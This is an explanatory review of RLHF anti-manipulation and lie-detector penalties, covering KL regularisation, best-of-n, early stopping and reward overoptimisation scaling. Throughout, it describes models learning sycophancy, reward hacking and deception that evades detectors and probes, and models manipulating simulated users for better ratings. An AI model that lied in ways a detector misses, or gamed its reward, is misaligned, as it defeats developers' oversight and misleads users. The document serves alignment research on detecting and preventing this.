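# Do KL penalties, best-of-n limits and early stopping keep anti-manipulation penalties effective?

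## What is an anti-manipulation penalty, and what limits how hard it is optimised?

An anti-manipulation penalty lowers a language model's training score whenever a detector flags a response as manipulative, deceptive or sycophantic (agreeing with users whether or not they are right). Such penalties are part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the stage of training in which a model that already writes fluent text learns which answers people prefer.

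RLHF usually has two steps. First, raters compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and developers fit a reward model to their choices. The reward model is a second network that assigns each response y a number r(y), and the difference between two responses' numbers predicts which one a rater would pick. Under the common Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a rater prefers y to y′ is 1/(1 + e^−(r(y) − r(y′))), so a difference of zero means 50% and a difference of one means about 73%. Second, developers train the language model to write responses with high rewards. The language model is called the policy in this step because it defines a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. The reference model is a copy of the language model as it was at the start of this step.

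The reward is only a proxy for what developers want, and it often favours agreement. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, took questions on which a user had voiced a wrong belief and scored sets of possible answers with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, answers that endorsed the error earned a higher average reward than answers that corrected it. The simplest remedy is to subtract something:

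R(y) = r(y) − λ·m(y)

Here m(y) is the detector's score for the response, λ is the weight the developer gives that score, and R is the penalised reward that training maximises. The detector may be a probe (a small classifier applied to a network's internal activations) or another language model used as a judge.

### Measured and true manipulation

The developer cares about a different quantity, M(y), which is 1 if the response really is manipulative and 0 if it is not. M does not appear in the formula, and it is hard to define even in principle. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) sorted existing definitions along four axes (incentives, intent, covertness and harm) and found neither a consensus definition nor reliable measurement tools. A single response gives a detector at most indirect evidence about these axes. For example, covertness depends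 on what the user is aware of, and harm depends on what happens to the user afterwards.

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) define manipulation as influence that circumvents or degrades a person's capacity to reason. Deception, which means deliberately causing false beliefs, is a special case. They distinguish harm in the process, which is present in any attempt, from harm in the outcome, which occurs only if the attempt succeeds and leaves the person worse off. In nine studies with 10,101 participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and India, they measured how often Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues and how much participants changed their beliefs or behaviour. The frequency of cues did not consistently predict the change. So even if a detector counted cues without error, a penalty based on it could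 reduce the cues while people were still misled and harmed.

Lying is easier to score. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, count a response as deceptive if it directly contradicts the earlier context of the conversation, so M is known for every example. A detector's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of deceptive responses it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of honest responses it flags. A developer can raise the TPR by moving the detector's threshold, but this also raises the FPR. When Cundy and Gleave let the FPR of their probe rise from 0 to 25%, its TPR rose from about 35% to 99.8%.

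Both rates depend on the batch of responses as well as on the detector. A detector with a TPR of 99% on lies collected before training may have a lower TPR on the lies the policy writes after a thousand updates.

This leaves three kinds of response. The table uses the rewards Cundy and Gleave chose, rewritten as a penalty with λ = 3.

| Response | r(y) | m(y) | R(y) = r(y) − 3·m(y) |
|---|---|---|---|
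| Honest | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Deceptive and flagged | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Deceptive and unflagged | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The lie starts with a higher reward than the truth because the simulated rater scores it higher when nothing reveals that it is a lie. In a fourth case, the detector flags an honest response by mistake. Under the plain formula, that response would earn 1 − 3 = −2, less than a lie that the detector caught. A high false positive rate therefore wastes reviewers' time and also pushes the policy away from honest answers that resemble lies.

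### Where the detector enters training

The formula includes the detector's score directly in the reward. Papadatos and Freedman (2024) did this in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, using a probe that reads the reward model's activations. Their score has no upper or lower limit and is negative for responses that look independent of the user's opinion, so the penalty also gives those responses a bonus with no upper limit. In a commercial example, described in the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI scored the model's responses for sycophancy on conversations resembling real use and used the scores as a reward signal.

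A detector can also be applied earlier, to the preference labels that train the reward model. In Cundy and Gleave's scheme, responses that the detector flags go to an expensive labeller who recognises lies, and the rest go to a cheap labeller who prefers an unnoticed lie to the truth. An honest response keeps its reward of 1 even if flagged, because the expensive labeller sees that it is true. The Bradley-Terry formula then turns the rewards into labels, so that an unflagged lie beats the truth about 73% of the time and a flagged lie about 12% of the time. (Cundy and Gleave print 5% for the flagged lie, but their formula gives 12%.) Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) applied the scheme to larger models in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*. They keep the detector out of the reinforcement learning step because models under direct pressure from a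 monitor can learn to evade it. The policy is still under indirect pressure, because it learns from a reward model trained on labels that favour unflagged lies.

Filtering is a gentler measure than a penalty. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. A second language model vetoed conversations in which the assistant behaved harmfully, and these were removed from the training data. The policy therefore gets no reward for vetoed conversations, whereas a penalty would subtract reward for each one flagged. In one variant, Williams and colleagues kept the vetoed conversations as negative examples, which makes the filter close to a penalty.

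A developer can instead choose how often the unwanted behaviour may occur, which then determines the penalty weight. Shapira and colleagues impose a hard constraint that the trained policy may endorse a user's false belief no more often than the reference model does. Among all policies that satisfy it, they select the one closest to what ordinary RLHF would have produced. They prove that, in the ideal case, RLHF yields this same policy with the reward r(y) − λ·A(y), where A is 1 for agreement and 0 for correction, at a suitable λ. The proof assumes that A is correct, and Shapira and colleagues did not test the corrected reward in a training run.

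Most of the evidence about these methods concerns lying or sycophancy. Cundy and Gleave, and later Hollinsworth and colleagues, test for lies about facts stated in the prompt. Papadatos and Freedman test whether a model praises a poem more when the user likes it. OpenAI reports that its sycophancy score on a fixed set of conversations fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model, and that in early tests on real traffic sycophancy became 69% less common for free users and 75% for paying ones. These figures are encouraging, but OpenAI's account of them omits the penalty's weight, how far the model moved from its reference, and whether the grader behind the results differed from the one that supplied the reward.

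Manipulation in the full sense, influencing people against their own interests, has been studied much less than lies and flattery. Williams and colleagues come closest to studying it. Their simulated users sought support for harmful habits, advice on whether to take a risk, or help with a failed booking, and the models learned to encourage, mislead or steer them when that earned better ratings. Filtering gave mixed results. Akbulut and colleagues measured effects on real people but did not train a model against a detector. Since none of this work both trains against a detector and measures effects on real people, how a penalty affects users has to be inferred largely from research on lies and flattery.

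### Three limits on optimisation

However the detector is used, training pushes the policy towards responses that score well, including those that score well by mistake. Developers commonly limit this by penalising distance from the reference model, choosing among only a few samples, or ending training early.

The usual measure of distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For a given prompt it is

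KL(π ‖ π_ref) = average over y drawn from π of log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

where π is the policy and π_ref the reference model. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Two identical models have a divergence of zero. A policy that confined itself to one tenth of the reference model's responses, by probability, and kept their relative proportions would stand log 10, or about 2.3 nats, away. The measure registers how much the distribution has moved and is blind to whether the move was towards honesty or away from it.

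In KL-regularised training the policy maximises the average of R(y) minus β·KL(π ‖ π_ref). The coefficient β sets the price of each nat, so a higher β means stronger restraint. (Shapira and colleagues use the same letter for the reciprocal, and their larger β means weaker restraint.) As Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, set out, the problem has an exact solution:

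π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · e^(R(y)/β)

The optimal policy multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by a factor that grows with its penalised reward, then rescales the results to sum to one. As β falls from very high to very low, this policy goes from nearly matching the reference model to concentrating on the highest-scoring responses. Real training only approximates this solution, and the same β can produce quite different divergences in models of different sizes. Hollinsworth and colleagues therefore set a target divergence of 0.15 and let a controller adjust β during training.

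Best-of-n sampling involves no training of the policy at all. The developer draws n responses from the reference model, scores them, and keeps the one with the highest reward. A larger n means harder optimisation, and for a long time researchers stated the resulting divergence as

log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula gives 1.8 nats for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000, so about sixty times as many samples add about four nats. Beirami and colleagues proved that the expression is in general an upper bound. It is close to exact when the model has so many possible responses that samples rarely repeat, but when they do repeat, the true divergence can be far lower. In their example, a model has only two equally likely outputs, one better than the other, and the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*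 (2024) derives the same bound from the statistics of ordered samples. The formula should be a fair guide for long free-form answers, but it overstates how far selection has moved the output for short or formulaic ones.

Early stopping, the least formal of the three limits, means ending training, or going back to an earlier saved version, before the policy has fully optimised the proxy reward. It is hard to know when to stop, because the developer can see R during training but not M. Choosing the version with the highest R does not provide this protection. Williams and colleagues chose that version, reasoning that a developer would do so in practice, so their results describe training without early stopping.

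### Outweighed and evaded penalties

The exact solution above shows the difference between two ways a penalty can fail. With the rewards in the table and β = 1, we can use it to calculate how training changes the odds of a lie against an honest response.

If λ is only 0.5, a flagged lie still earns 1.5 against 1 for the truth, and its odds rise by a factor of e^0.5, about 1.6. The penalty is outweighed because the developer set λ too low, even though the detector caught the lie. At λ = 3 the factor drops to 0.14, and at λ = 10 to about 0.0001. But the odds of an unflagged lie rise by a factor of 2.7 at all three settings, because λ is multiplied by zero. In that case the policy has evaded the penalty, and the fault is in m.

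When the original reward outweighs the penalty, a larger penalty weight λ can fix the problem. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest λ that stops agreement with false beliefs from increasing. It is β·log(E₁/E₀), or zero if that is negative, where E₁ is the average of e^(r/β) over the reference model's agreeing responses and E₀ is the same average over its correcting ones. If all agreeing responses earned one reward and all correcting responses another, this would be the difference between the two rewards. But rewards vary within each group, and as β falls, the averages depend increasingly on the few highest-scoring responses. A λ that is large enough when β restrains optimisation strongly may therefore be too small when β is lower. Papadatos and Freedman, who had no such formula, set λ so that the penalty varied three quarters as much as the original reward across responses to the same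 prompt. They deliberately gave the original reward more influence than the penalty, so a response that raters would like enough can still score well despite being penalised.

An outweighed penalty is also easier to notice than an evaded one, because the detector keeps flagging responses and the flags show up in the logs. When the policy evades a penalty, the flags become rarer, just as they would if the model had become honest, and the developer needs an independent measure of M to tell which has happened. Cundy and Gleave acknowledge that their scheme leaves the incentive to evade in place, because the best-scoring policy is still one that lies and escapes detection. Shapira and colleagues, whose theorem assumes a perfect detector, warn that any practical one will be noisy and that optimising against it risks exploiting its systematic errors. Raising λ does not remove those errors. The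 developer needs either a better detector or less optimisation, and β, n and the stopping point are supposed to limit optimisation.

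## What do reward-model scaling results show, and has a penalty ever been added to them?

To choose β, n or a stopping point, developers need to know how far they can optimise a proxy reward before it stops tracking what people want. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first systematic measurements of this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They studied ordinary reward models, with no penalty for manipulation. Because fitting reliable curves takes many expensive human judgements, they used a large reward model in place of human raters.

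This gold reward model had 6 billion parameters, and its scores were treated as the truth. Gao and colleagues used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, held out a tenth for validation, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and scored the resulting responses with the gold model. They optimised with either best-of-n or PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the policy in small steps).

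With both methods, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose at first and later fell, a pattern called overoptimisation. One example in the paper is a riddle that asks what is full of holes but still holds water. Among 10 samples, a small proxy scored "A sponge" highest, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Among 100 samples, it scored a sentence about tornadoes highest, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000 samples, the top answer was about potholes and had a gold score of 0.55. Results for single prompts are therefore erratic, and the pattern is clear only in averages over many prompts.

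### Two curves and their peaks

The averages follow simple formulas when distance is measured as d = √KL. Gao and colleagues call the two coefficients α and β, but the formulas below use a and b because β already stands for the KL coefficient.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in gold reward | d(a − b·d) | d(a − b·log d) |
| Distance at the peak | a/(2b) | e^(a/b − 1) |
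| Gain at the peak | a²/(4b) | b·e^(a/b − 1) |
| Distance at which the gain is gone | a/b | e^(a/b) |

The gain is relative to the starting policy, in standard deviations of the gold score. Roughly, a is how fast optimisation pays at first and b is how fast the proxy's errors eat into the profit. Each method and each proxy has its own pair of values. Only the first row comes from the paper, and the rest follows from it. For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is a − 2b·d, which reaches zero at d = a/(2b). (A caption in the paper gives a/(2b) as the maximum score, but by the formula it is the place where the maximum occurs.)

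If a = 1 and b = 0.2, for illustration, the best-of-n peak is at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, which corresponds to about 1,400 samples. If a better proxy halved b, the peak would move to 25 nats, which would require about 200 billion samples. A developer with a good proxy may therefore never draw enough samples to see the decline. Reinforcement learning has no such practical limit, because each update starts from the policy produced by the last one. Without a KL penalty, its divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

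Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it correctly predicted their later results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The formula for reinforcement learning is less reliable. It has an infinite slope at zero, and they say it probably fails there. Below 1 nat, log d is negative, so a larger b would increase the gain, which makes little sense. The lie-detector experiments of Hollinsworth and colleagues had a target of 0.15 nats, which is in this region, so the formula doesn't help in interpreting them.

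Better proxies can take more optimisation. In reinforcement learning, a single value of the coefficient a fitted every proxy size, and b fell smoothly as the proxy grew. More training data helped too, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance. In a comparison of just two policy sizes, the policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than the one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but both peaked at almost the same divergence.

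Gao and colleagues also calculated how much fresh labels should raise the gold reward. If a developer retrains the reward model k times at equal intervals, a and b stay the same in each round, and the distances add up, the final gold reward increases by b·d·log k. They did not run this experiment, and the formula must break down for large k, when each round covers too short a distance.

There are two reasons for caution in applying these curves elsewhere. First, reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same progress, so a developer can infer little about one method from a divergence that is harmless under the other. The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead. Second, the policies were too weak to manipulate the proxy on purpose, and Gao and colleagues warn that the laws may break down for models that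 can. Models may well start to manipulate a penalty against deception sooner than they would an ordinary reward model.

### A KL penalty that worked like early stopping

Gao and colleagues trained most of these policies without a KL penalty. In one set of runs, with a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each, they varied the penalty coefficient β. A higher β made the policy settle at a smaller divergence, but the gold reward at any given divergence was the same for every β they tried. A run with a penalty ended at a point that a run without one had passed through, so they compare the penalty to early stopping.

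The penalty increased the proxy reward at a given divergence but did not change the gold reward, so the gap between them widened. A developer who watched only the proxy would have thought the penalty was helping.

Gao and colleagues warn that they mostly used default settings for PPO, and that they had seen some evidence that this result in particular could depend on such settings. PPO also limits how far each update moves the policy from a recent version of itself. This limit slows the drift away from the reference model and, for reasons the researchers do not know, seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit KL penalty did.

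The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) states as a general rule that a higher KL penalty reduces overoptimisation at a given divergence but requires more training steps. Gao and colleagues measured the opposite. Their direct measurement deserves more weight than a general statement, but it comes from one configuration, and they attach a warning to it themselves.

Some later evidence fits the early-stopping account. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the experiment with openly available models and deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons. With a single reward model, they needed β = 0.2 to eliminate overoptimisation, and this significantly reduced the policy's final gold reward. We would expect this if a strong penalty stops the policy before its gold reward declines, but also before that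 reward reaches its peak.

If β only decides where on the curve the policy stops, a developer still has to know where the curve turns down, and this can vary from model to model. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) trained policies of three sizes on an objective with no reference model. At similar divergences, the 2.8-billion-parameter policy overoptimised severely, while the 1-billion and 6.9-billion policies did not immediately collapse. This is in tension with the earlier work, where two policy sizes peaked at about the same divergence, and it suggests that a fixed limit in nats is a poor safety rule.

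There is also a conceptual reason to expect little more from the KL penalty. A policy kept close to the reference model is still maximising a flawed reward. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) accordingly describes KL control as a last-resort hedge, which limits the damage by limiting how far the policy moves but does not correct the proxy reward.

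### How much divergence the training data can support

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped, but they could not find a clean law for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and K is the divergence allowed, in nats, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

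The reason is easiest to see in their simplified model, where the gold rewards of different responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The gain has two separate upper limits.

One limit on the gain comes from the policy's divergence from the reference model. A policy K nats from the reference model can do about as well as the best of e^K random responses, and the best of N draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ is about σ√(2 log N) above the average. Aouad and colleagues show that the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

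The other ceiling comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and in this model they provide no information about any other response. If a fraction p of all responses is relevant to a given prompt, on average at most 2pM of the responses in the data are candidates for it. Even a developer who knew exactly how good each candidate was could only choose the best one, so the gain is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

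The smaller of the two ceilings applies. Once K exceeds about log(pM), the comparisons provide no information to support further divergence, and Aouad and colleagues conclude that K should grow only with the logarithm of M. Ten times as many comparisons would justify raising K by 2.3 nats, and twice as many would justify raising it by 0.7.

Their experiment used a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxy models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and paired them to make up to 300,000 comparisons. They then tested best-of-n and an idealised version of KL-regularised training on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. The idealised version reweighted the sampled responses by the exact solution instead of training a policy. For each number of comparisons M, from 600 to 300,000, they recorded the highest gold reward reached at any optimisation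 strength.

With the smallest proxy, clean labels and best-of-n, a curve in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for a curve in √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. The √log M curve explained 97.0% to 99.2% across all the settings with clean labels, and 94.7% to 96.3% with noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the clean ones.

The data clearly rule out fast growth but are less decisive about √log M. For the smallest proxy, a curve in log M fit just as well (99.0% with clean labels, and slightly better than √log M with noisy ones), although statistical tests favoured √log M for the larger proxies with clean labels. If the peak gain grew with log M, and gain still grew with √K, the budget could grow with the square of log M, which is still slow.

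The rule for K has less support than the curve for the peak, because Aouad and colleagues fitted the height of the peak against M but not the divergence at which it occurred. Their theorem is also about the best achievable gain. With an ideally calibrated proxy, expected proxy reward equals expected gold reward, so extra optimisation would neither help nor hurt. The decline that Gao and colleagues observed must come from proxies that are inaccurate on responses they have little information about, and the theorem does not describe how fast that decline happens.

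Aouad and colleagues studied only preference data, so applying their result to lie detectors is an inference. Developers usually have far fewer labelled lies than labelled preferences. Two of the datasets Hollinsworth and colleagues used to train detectors had 1,000 and 612 examples. If the same logarithmic rule held, a detector trained on 612 labels would support a budget about 6 nats smaller than a reward model trained on 300,000 comparisons, and a penalised reward would be safe only up to the smaller budget. I would not rely on the exact number, because the theorem assumes that the label on one response carries no information about any other, whereas a probe can generalise from a few hundred examples by using what the network already represents. Still, adding a detector trained on little data to a reward model trained on a lot of it seems to be a reason to optimise less.

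### A penalty on length

An anti-manipulation penalty changes the reward itself, and none of the results so far include such a change. The nearest thing in the scaling literature is a penalty on response length, which researchers measured in a different family of training methods.

Direct alignment algorithms, the best known of which is DPO (direct preference optimisation), don't use a separate reward model. They invert the exact solution of KL-regularised training to write the reward as β·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) plus a constant for each prompt, so a developer can fit the policy directly to the preference comparisons. Since there is no proxy score to track, it was unclear whether overoptimisation could happen.

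Overoptimisation can occur in direct alignment algorithms. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, used three of these algorithms and seven values of β to train models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. Instead of a gold reward, they used the win rate, the share of cases in which GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset. As the KL divergence increased, the win rate rose and then fell. Many runs with a low β peaked after a quarter of the training data and then got worse. The smallest model overoptimised almost at once, and the largest showed little or no decline under one of the three algorithms.

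The reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. So win rates also rise and then fall with these methods, but the results do not establish which equation best describes the pattern.

The length penalty comes from Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. Raters have a slight preference for longer answers, and DPO exaggerates it. In one dataset of dialogues the preferred answers averaged 80 tokens (word fragments) and the rejected ones 76, while models trained with DPO wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data. Park and colleagues therefore replaced the reward with

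r(y) − α·|y|

where |y| is the number of tokens and α is the weight. This has the same form as an anti-manipulation penalty, with length in place of the detector's score. In DPO the extra term enters as a margin on each comparison. When the preferred answer is also the longer one, the penalty attributes part of the preference to length, and the model learns less from that pair.

The penalty kept answers close to the length of the reference model's, with only a mild increase. Penalised models with a β of 0.05 wrote answers no longer than those of unpenalised models with a β of 0.5, ten times as high, although the penalised models had moved further from the reference model. Their win rates were also nearly 20% higher on dialogue and nearly 15% higher on summaries.

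Rafailov and colleagues then plotted win rate against divergence for the 2.8-billion-parameter model, with and without the penalty. The penalty changed the shape of the curve, but the win rate still rose and then fell. The penalised models did better once the comparison was corrected for length. At small divergences, however, they did worse than the ordinary models, and Rafailov and colleagues remark that the penalty may even have made overoptimisation worse.

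The "detector" in this experiment is a token count, which is exact, so no long answer can pass as a short one. The policy still overoptimised, presumably by exploiting other flaws in what it had learned from the comparisons. By the same reasoning, even a perfect lie detector would leave a policy free to exploit any other flaws in the reward. The experiment cannot test whether a penalised behaviour would return in a form the detector misses, because a token count catches every long answer.

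The evidence is also limited to one model size and one summarisation dataset. The judge was GPT-4, which is known to rate long answers higher, and this could have lowered the win rate of the models that wrote short ones.

Rafailov and colleagues also found a possible drawback of tight KL limits. Length alone predicted a larger share of the implicit reward in small models and in models kept close to the reference. They hypothesize that a model with little room to change learns the simplest features in the data first. If so, a tight limit would reduce total exploitation but shift what remains towards crude shortcuts. They tested this only for length.

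### A penalty on disagreement

A second kind of penalty had a better result. Coste and colleagues trained five proxy reward models on the same data with different random seeds and used the reward

R(y) = (average of the five scores) − λ·(variance of the five scores)

The idea is that the models' scores will tend to differ on responses where their scores are unreliable, which are the ones a policy would exploit. Coste and colleagues also tried using the lowest of the five scores, which needs no λ.

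Neither method showed overoptimisation in best-of-n up to 12,500 samples, about 8.4 nats. With noisy labels, the plain average of the five scores did overoptimise, so the improvement did not come just from having more models. Both methods also reduced overoptimisation over 3,000 steps of PPO, but eliminating it took an additional KL penalty of 0.01. That penalty was a twentieth of what a single reward model had needed, and it caused no notable loss of performance. Disagreement among the five scores grew by about 20% during training with the variance penalty and by about 150% when the policy maximised the plain average.

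*Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) reports a similar result for summarisation. Overoptimisation was significant when the policy maximised the average score, but disappeared when training subtracted a term for uncertainty. With this penalty, the final proxy score was lower and the final gold score was higher.

These penalties work poorly when the reward models share the same errors, though. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles reduced reward hacking but left some kinds in place, because all the models in the ensemble made similar errors. If five reward models all overrate a response by similar amounts, their variance is low and the penalty is close to zero. Similarly, an anti-manipulation penalty doesn't apply to a lie that goes unflagged.

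I think the variance and length penalties gave different results mostly because they target different things. Variance is a rough estimate of where the reward is wrong, so subtracting it addresses overoptimisation directly, whereas length is one specific symptom. Manipulation is also a specific symptom, so the gold reward under an anti-manipulation penalty would probably behave as it did under the length penalty. But a detector's score is an imperfect signal, as variance is, so the penalty would also have errors that the policy could exploit.

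### No curve for deception

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a scaling curve that plots true deception or manipulation against optimisation strength for a reward that includes an anti-deception or anti-manipulation term. The searches behind this finding were not exhaustive.

In the closest work, Hollinsworth and colleagues looked for scaling trends in lie-detector training, but they varied model size at a fixed divergence. Cundy and Gleave had earlier varied the KL coefficient β while holding the detector's true positive rate constant, which allows a comparison between stronger and weaker KL regularisation but does not provide a fitted law. Hollinsworth and colleagues also cite a 2026 experiment by Taufeeque and colleagues that put a deception probe directly into the reinforcement learning reward, where enough KL regularisation or a suitable penalty weight prevented evasion.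 In best-of-n sampling, Papadatos and Freedman found that more optimisation increased sycophancy under the original reward and reduced it under the penalised one.

Researchers could measure the missing curve by adapting the experiment of Gao and colleagues. They would subtract a detector's score from the proxy reward, then record the gold reward and the true rate of deception at each divergence, using something other than that detector to judge deception. The two curves might turn at different points. The gold reward could still be rising when undetected deception begins to spread, particularly if the gold model, like many human raters, gives high scores to lies it fails to detect.

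## Why would an imperfect penalty weaken as optimisation grows?

We lack a measured curve for deception, but theory can give the curve's shape for an idealised policy that reaches the exact optimum of KL-regularised training.

### The optimal policy under a KL penalty

For a single prompt, the policy maximises

Σ π(y)·R(y) − β·Σ π(y)·log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

Let Z be the average of e^(R/β) over the reference model's responses, and define

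π*(y) = π_ref(y)·e^(R(y)/β) / Z

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives R(y) = β·log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β·log Z. If we substitute this for R(y) in the objective, the reference model cancels and the objective becomes

β·log Z − β·KL(π ‖ π*)

β·log Z is the same for every policy, and the KL divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the only optimum. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) contains this proof, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula using a Lagrange multiplier. Physicists know π* as the Boltzmann distribution. Control theorists derived policies of this form in the 2000s, and language-model researchers later rediscovered them largely independently, according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026).

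The constant Z drops out when we compare two responses, a and b. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on reward hacking in diffusion models, states the result as

π*(a)/π*(b) = π_ref(a)/π_ref(b) · e^((R(a) − R(b))/β)

If response a earns one point more than response b, optimisation multiplies the odds of a over b by 2.7 at β = 1, 7.4 at β = 0.5, 148 at β = 0.2 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. Halving β squares the factor. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) emphasises that two responses with the same reward keep their original odds at every β. So optimisation makes an undetected lie more likely relative to a truthful response only if the lie earns more.

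### When a behaviour becomes more common

Shapira and colleagues turn this into a general condition. Let g(y) be 1 if a response shows some behaviour, such as agreeing with a false belief, and 0 otherwise. Their Theorem 1, with their β replaced by 1/β to match the convention used here, is

(rate under π*) − (rate under π_ref) = Cov( g, e^(R/β) ) / Z

where the covariance is over the reference model's responses. The behaviour becomes more common exactly when responses that show it have a higher average weight e^(R/β) than the rest. If p is the reference model's rate of the behaviour, and E₁ and E₀ are the average weights of responses with and without it, the change equals p(1 − p)(E₁ − E₀)/Z.

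When β is high, e^(R/β) is close to 1 + R/β, and whether a behaviour becomes more or less common depends only on whether responses with it get a higher average reward than responses without it. When β is low, the highest rewards in each group dominate that group's average of e^(R/β). A behaviour with a lower average reward can then become more common because a few examples of it get very high rewards.

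Shapira and colleagues give an example of such a reversal, in which every undesirable response earns 1, while desirable responses usually earn 0 and occasionally earn much more. If one desirable response in ten earns 5, the average desirable reward is only 0.5, so weak optimisation makes the undesirable behaviour more common. Below a β of about 3.3, the rare high rewards outweigh this effect, and the undesirable behaviour becomes less common than in the reference model. An anti-manipulation penalty risks the opposite reversal. Deception declines at first because the detector catches most of it, which lowers its average reward. But the lies that the detector misses keep their full reward, so deception increases again under stronger optimisation.

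The proof of Theorem 2 in the same paper contains a version that is easier to apply. As 1/β rises, the frequency of the behaviour changes at a rate equal to the covariance between the behaviour and the reward under the current policy. A penalty therefore stops reducing lying once the policy's remaining lies receive the same average reward as its other responses.

For best-of-n, Theorem 3 replaces the exponential weight with one based on rank. Let U(y) be the share of the reference model's responses that score no higher than y. Selection multiplies the probability of y by n·U(y)^(n−1), and the behaviour's rate changes by n·Cov(g, U^(n−1)). At n = 16, a response at the 99th percentile becomes about 14 times as likely, while a median response's probability falls almost to zero. Only responses above roughly the 83rd percentile become more likely at n = 16, and only about the top 2% do at n =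 256. Raising n has much the same effect as lowering β, except that best-of-n ignores the size of the reward gaps.

### Evidence from sycophancy

Shapira and colleagues looked for prompts where agreement gets a higher reward than correction. They generated 64 answers to each prompt under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to be accurate. The share of prompts where agreement got the higher reward was similar for reward models of about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, so a larger reward model did not remove the problem.

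To test whether these reward gaps predict the direction of change, they split the prompts by the sign of the gap and ran best-of-n with a different language model from the one that wrote the scored answers. Sycophancy rose with n on prompts where agreement earned more reward and fell on the others. The same model was also more sycophantic after PPO than before.

This is good evidence for the direction of the effect, and the change of language model makes it more convincing. It is weaker evidence that agreement itself raises the reward. Answers written under an instruction to support the user may also be warmer or more assertive, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or sentiment. At least one of the prompts they print has no factual answer for the user to get wrong, because it asks for the model's favourite colour. None of the experiments included a penalty.

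Shapira and colleagues also explain where such a gap comes from. If raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly, the average reward gap between agreeing and correcting answers equals the average log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer. The kind of answer that wins more often can therefore have the lower average reward. Suppose 95% of agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, and the other 5% are so bad that they lose 99.99% of the time. Agreement wins 57% of comparisons, but its average reward is slightly lower because the model assigns very low scores to answers that almost always lose. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but do not test, that the bias towards agreement is worse when the person who wrote a prompt also rates the answers, since that person may share the mistake in it.

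### The smallest penalty that prevents an increase

The smallest penalty weight that stops agreement from increasing is λ = β·log(E₁/E₀). Subtracting λ from the reward of every agreeing response multiplies E₁ by e^(−λ/β), which makes it equal to E₀. Because the penalty is the same for every agreeing response, it changes only the balance between agreeing and correcting answers. Any two answers of the same kind keep the relative odds that ordinary RLHF would have given them. The corrected policy therefore stays as close as possible to the result of ordinary RLHF and loses as little as possible of whatever else it learned from the reward.

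In principle λ differs for every prompt. Calculating it for each one would take a lot of computation, and the values might not carry over to new prompts, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a version with one λ for all prompts, which holds sycophancy constant on average.

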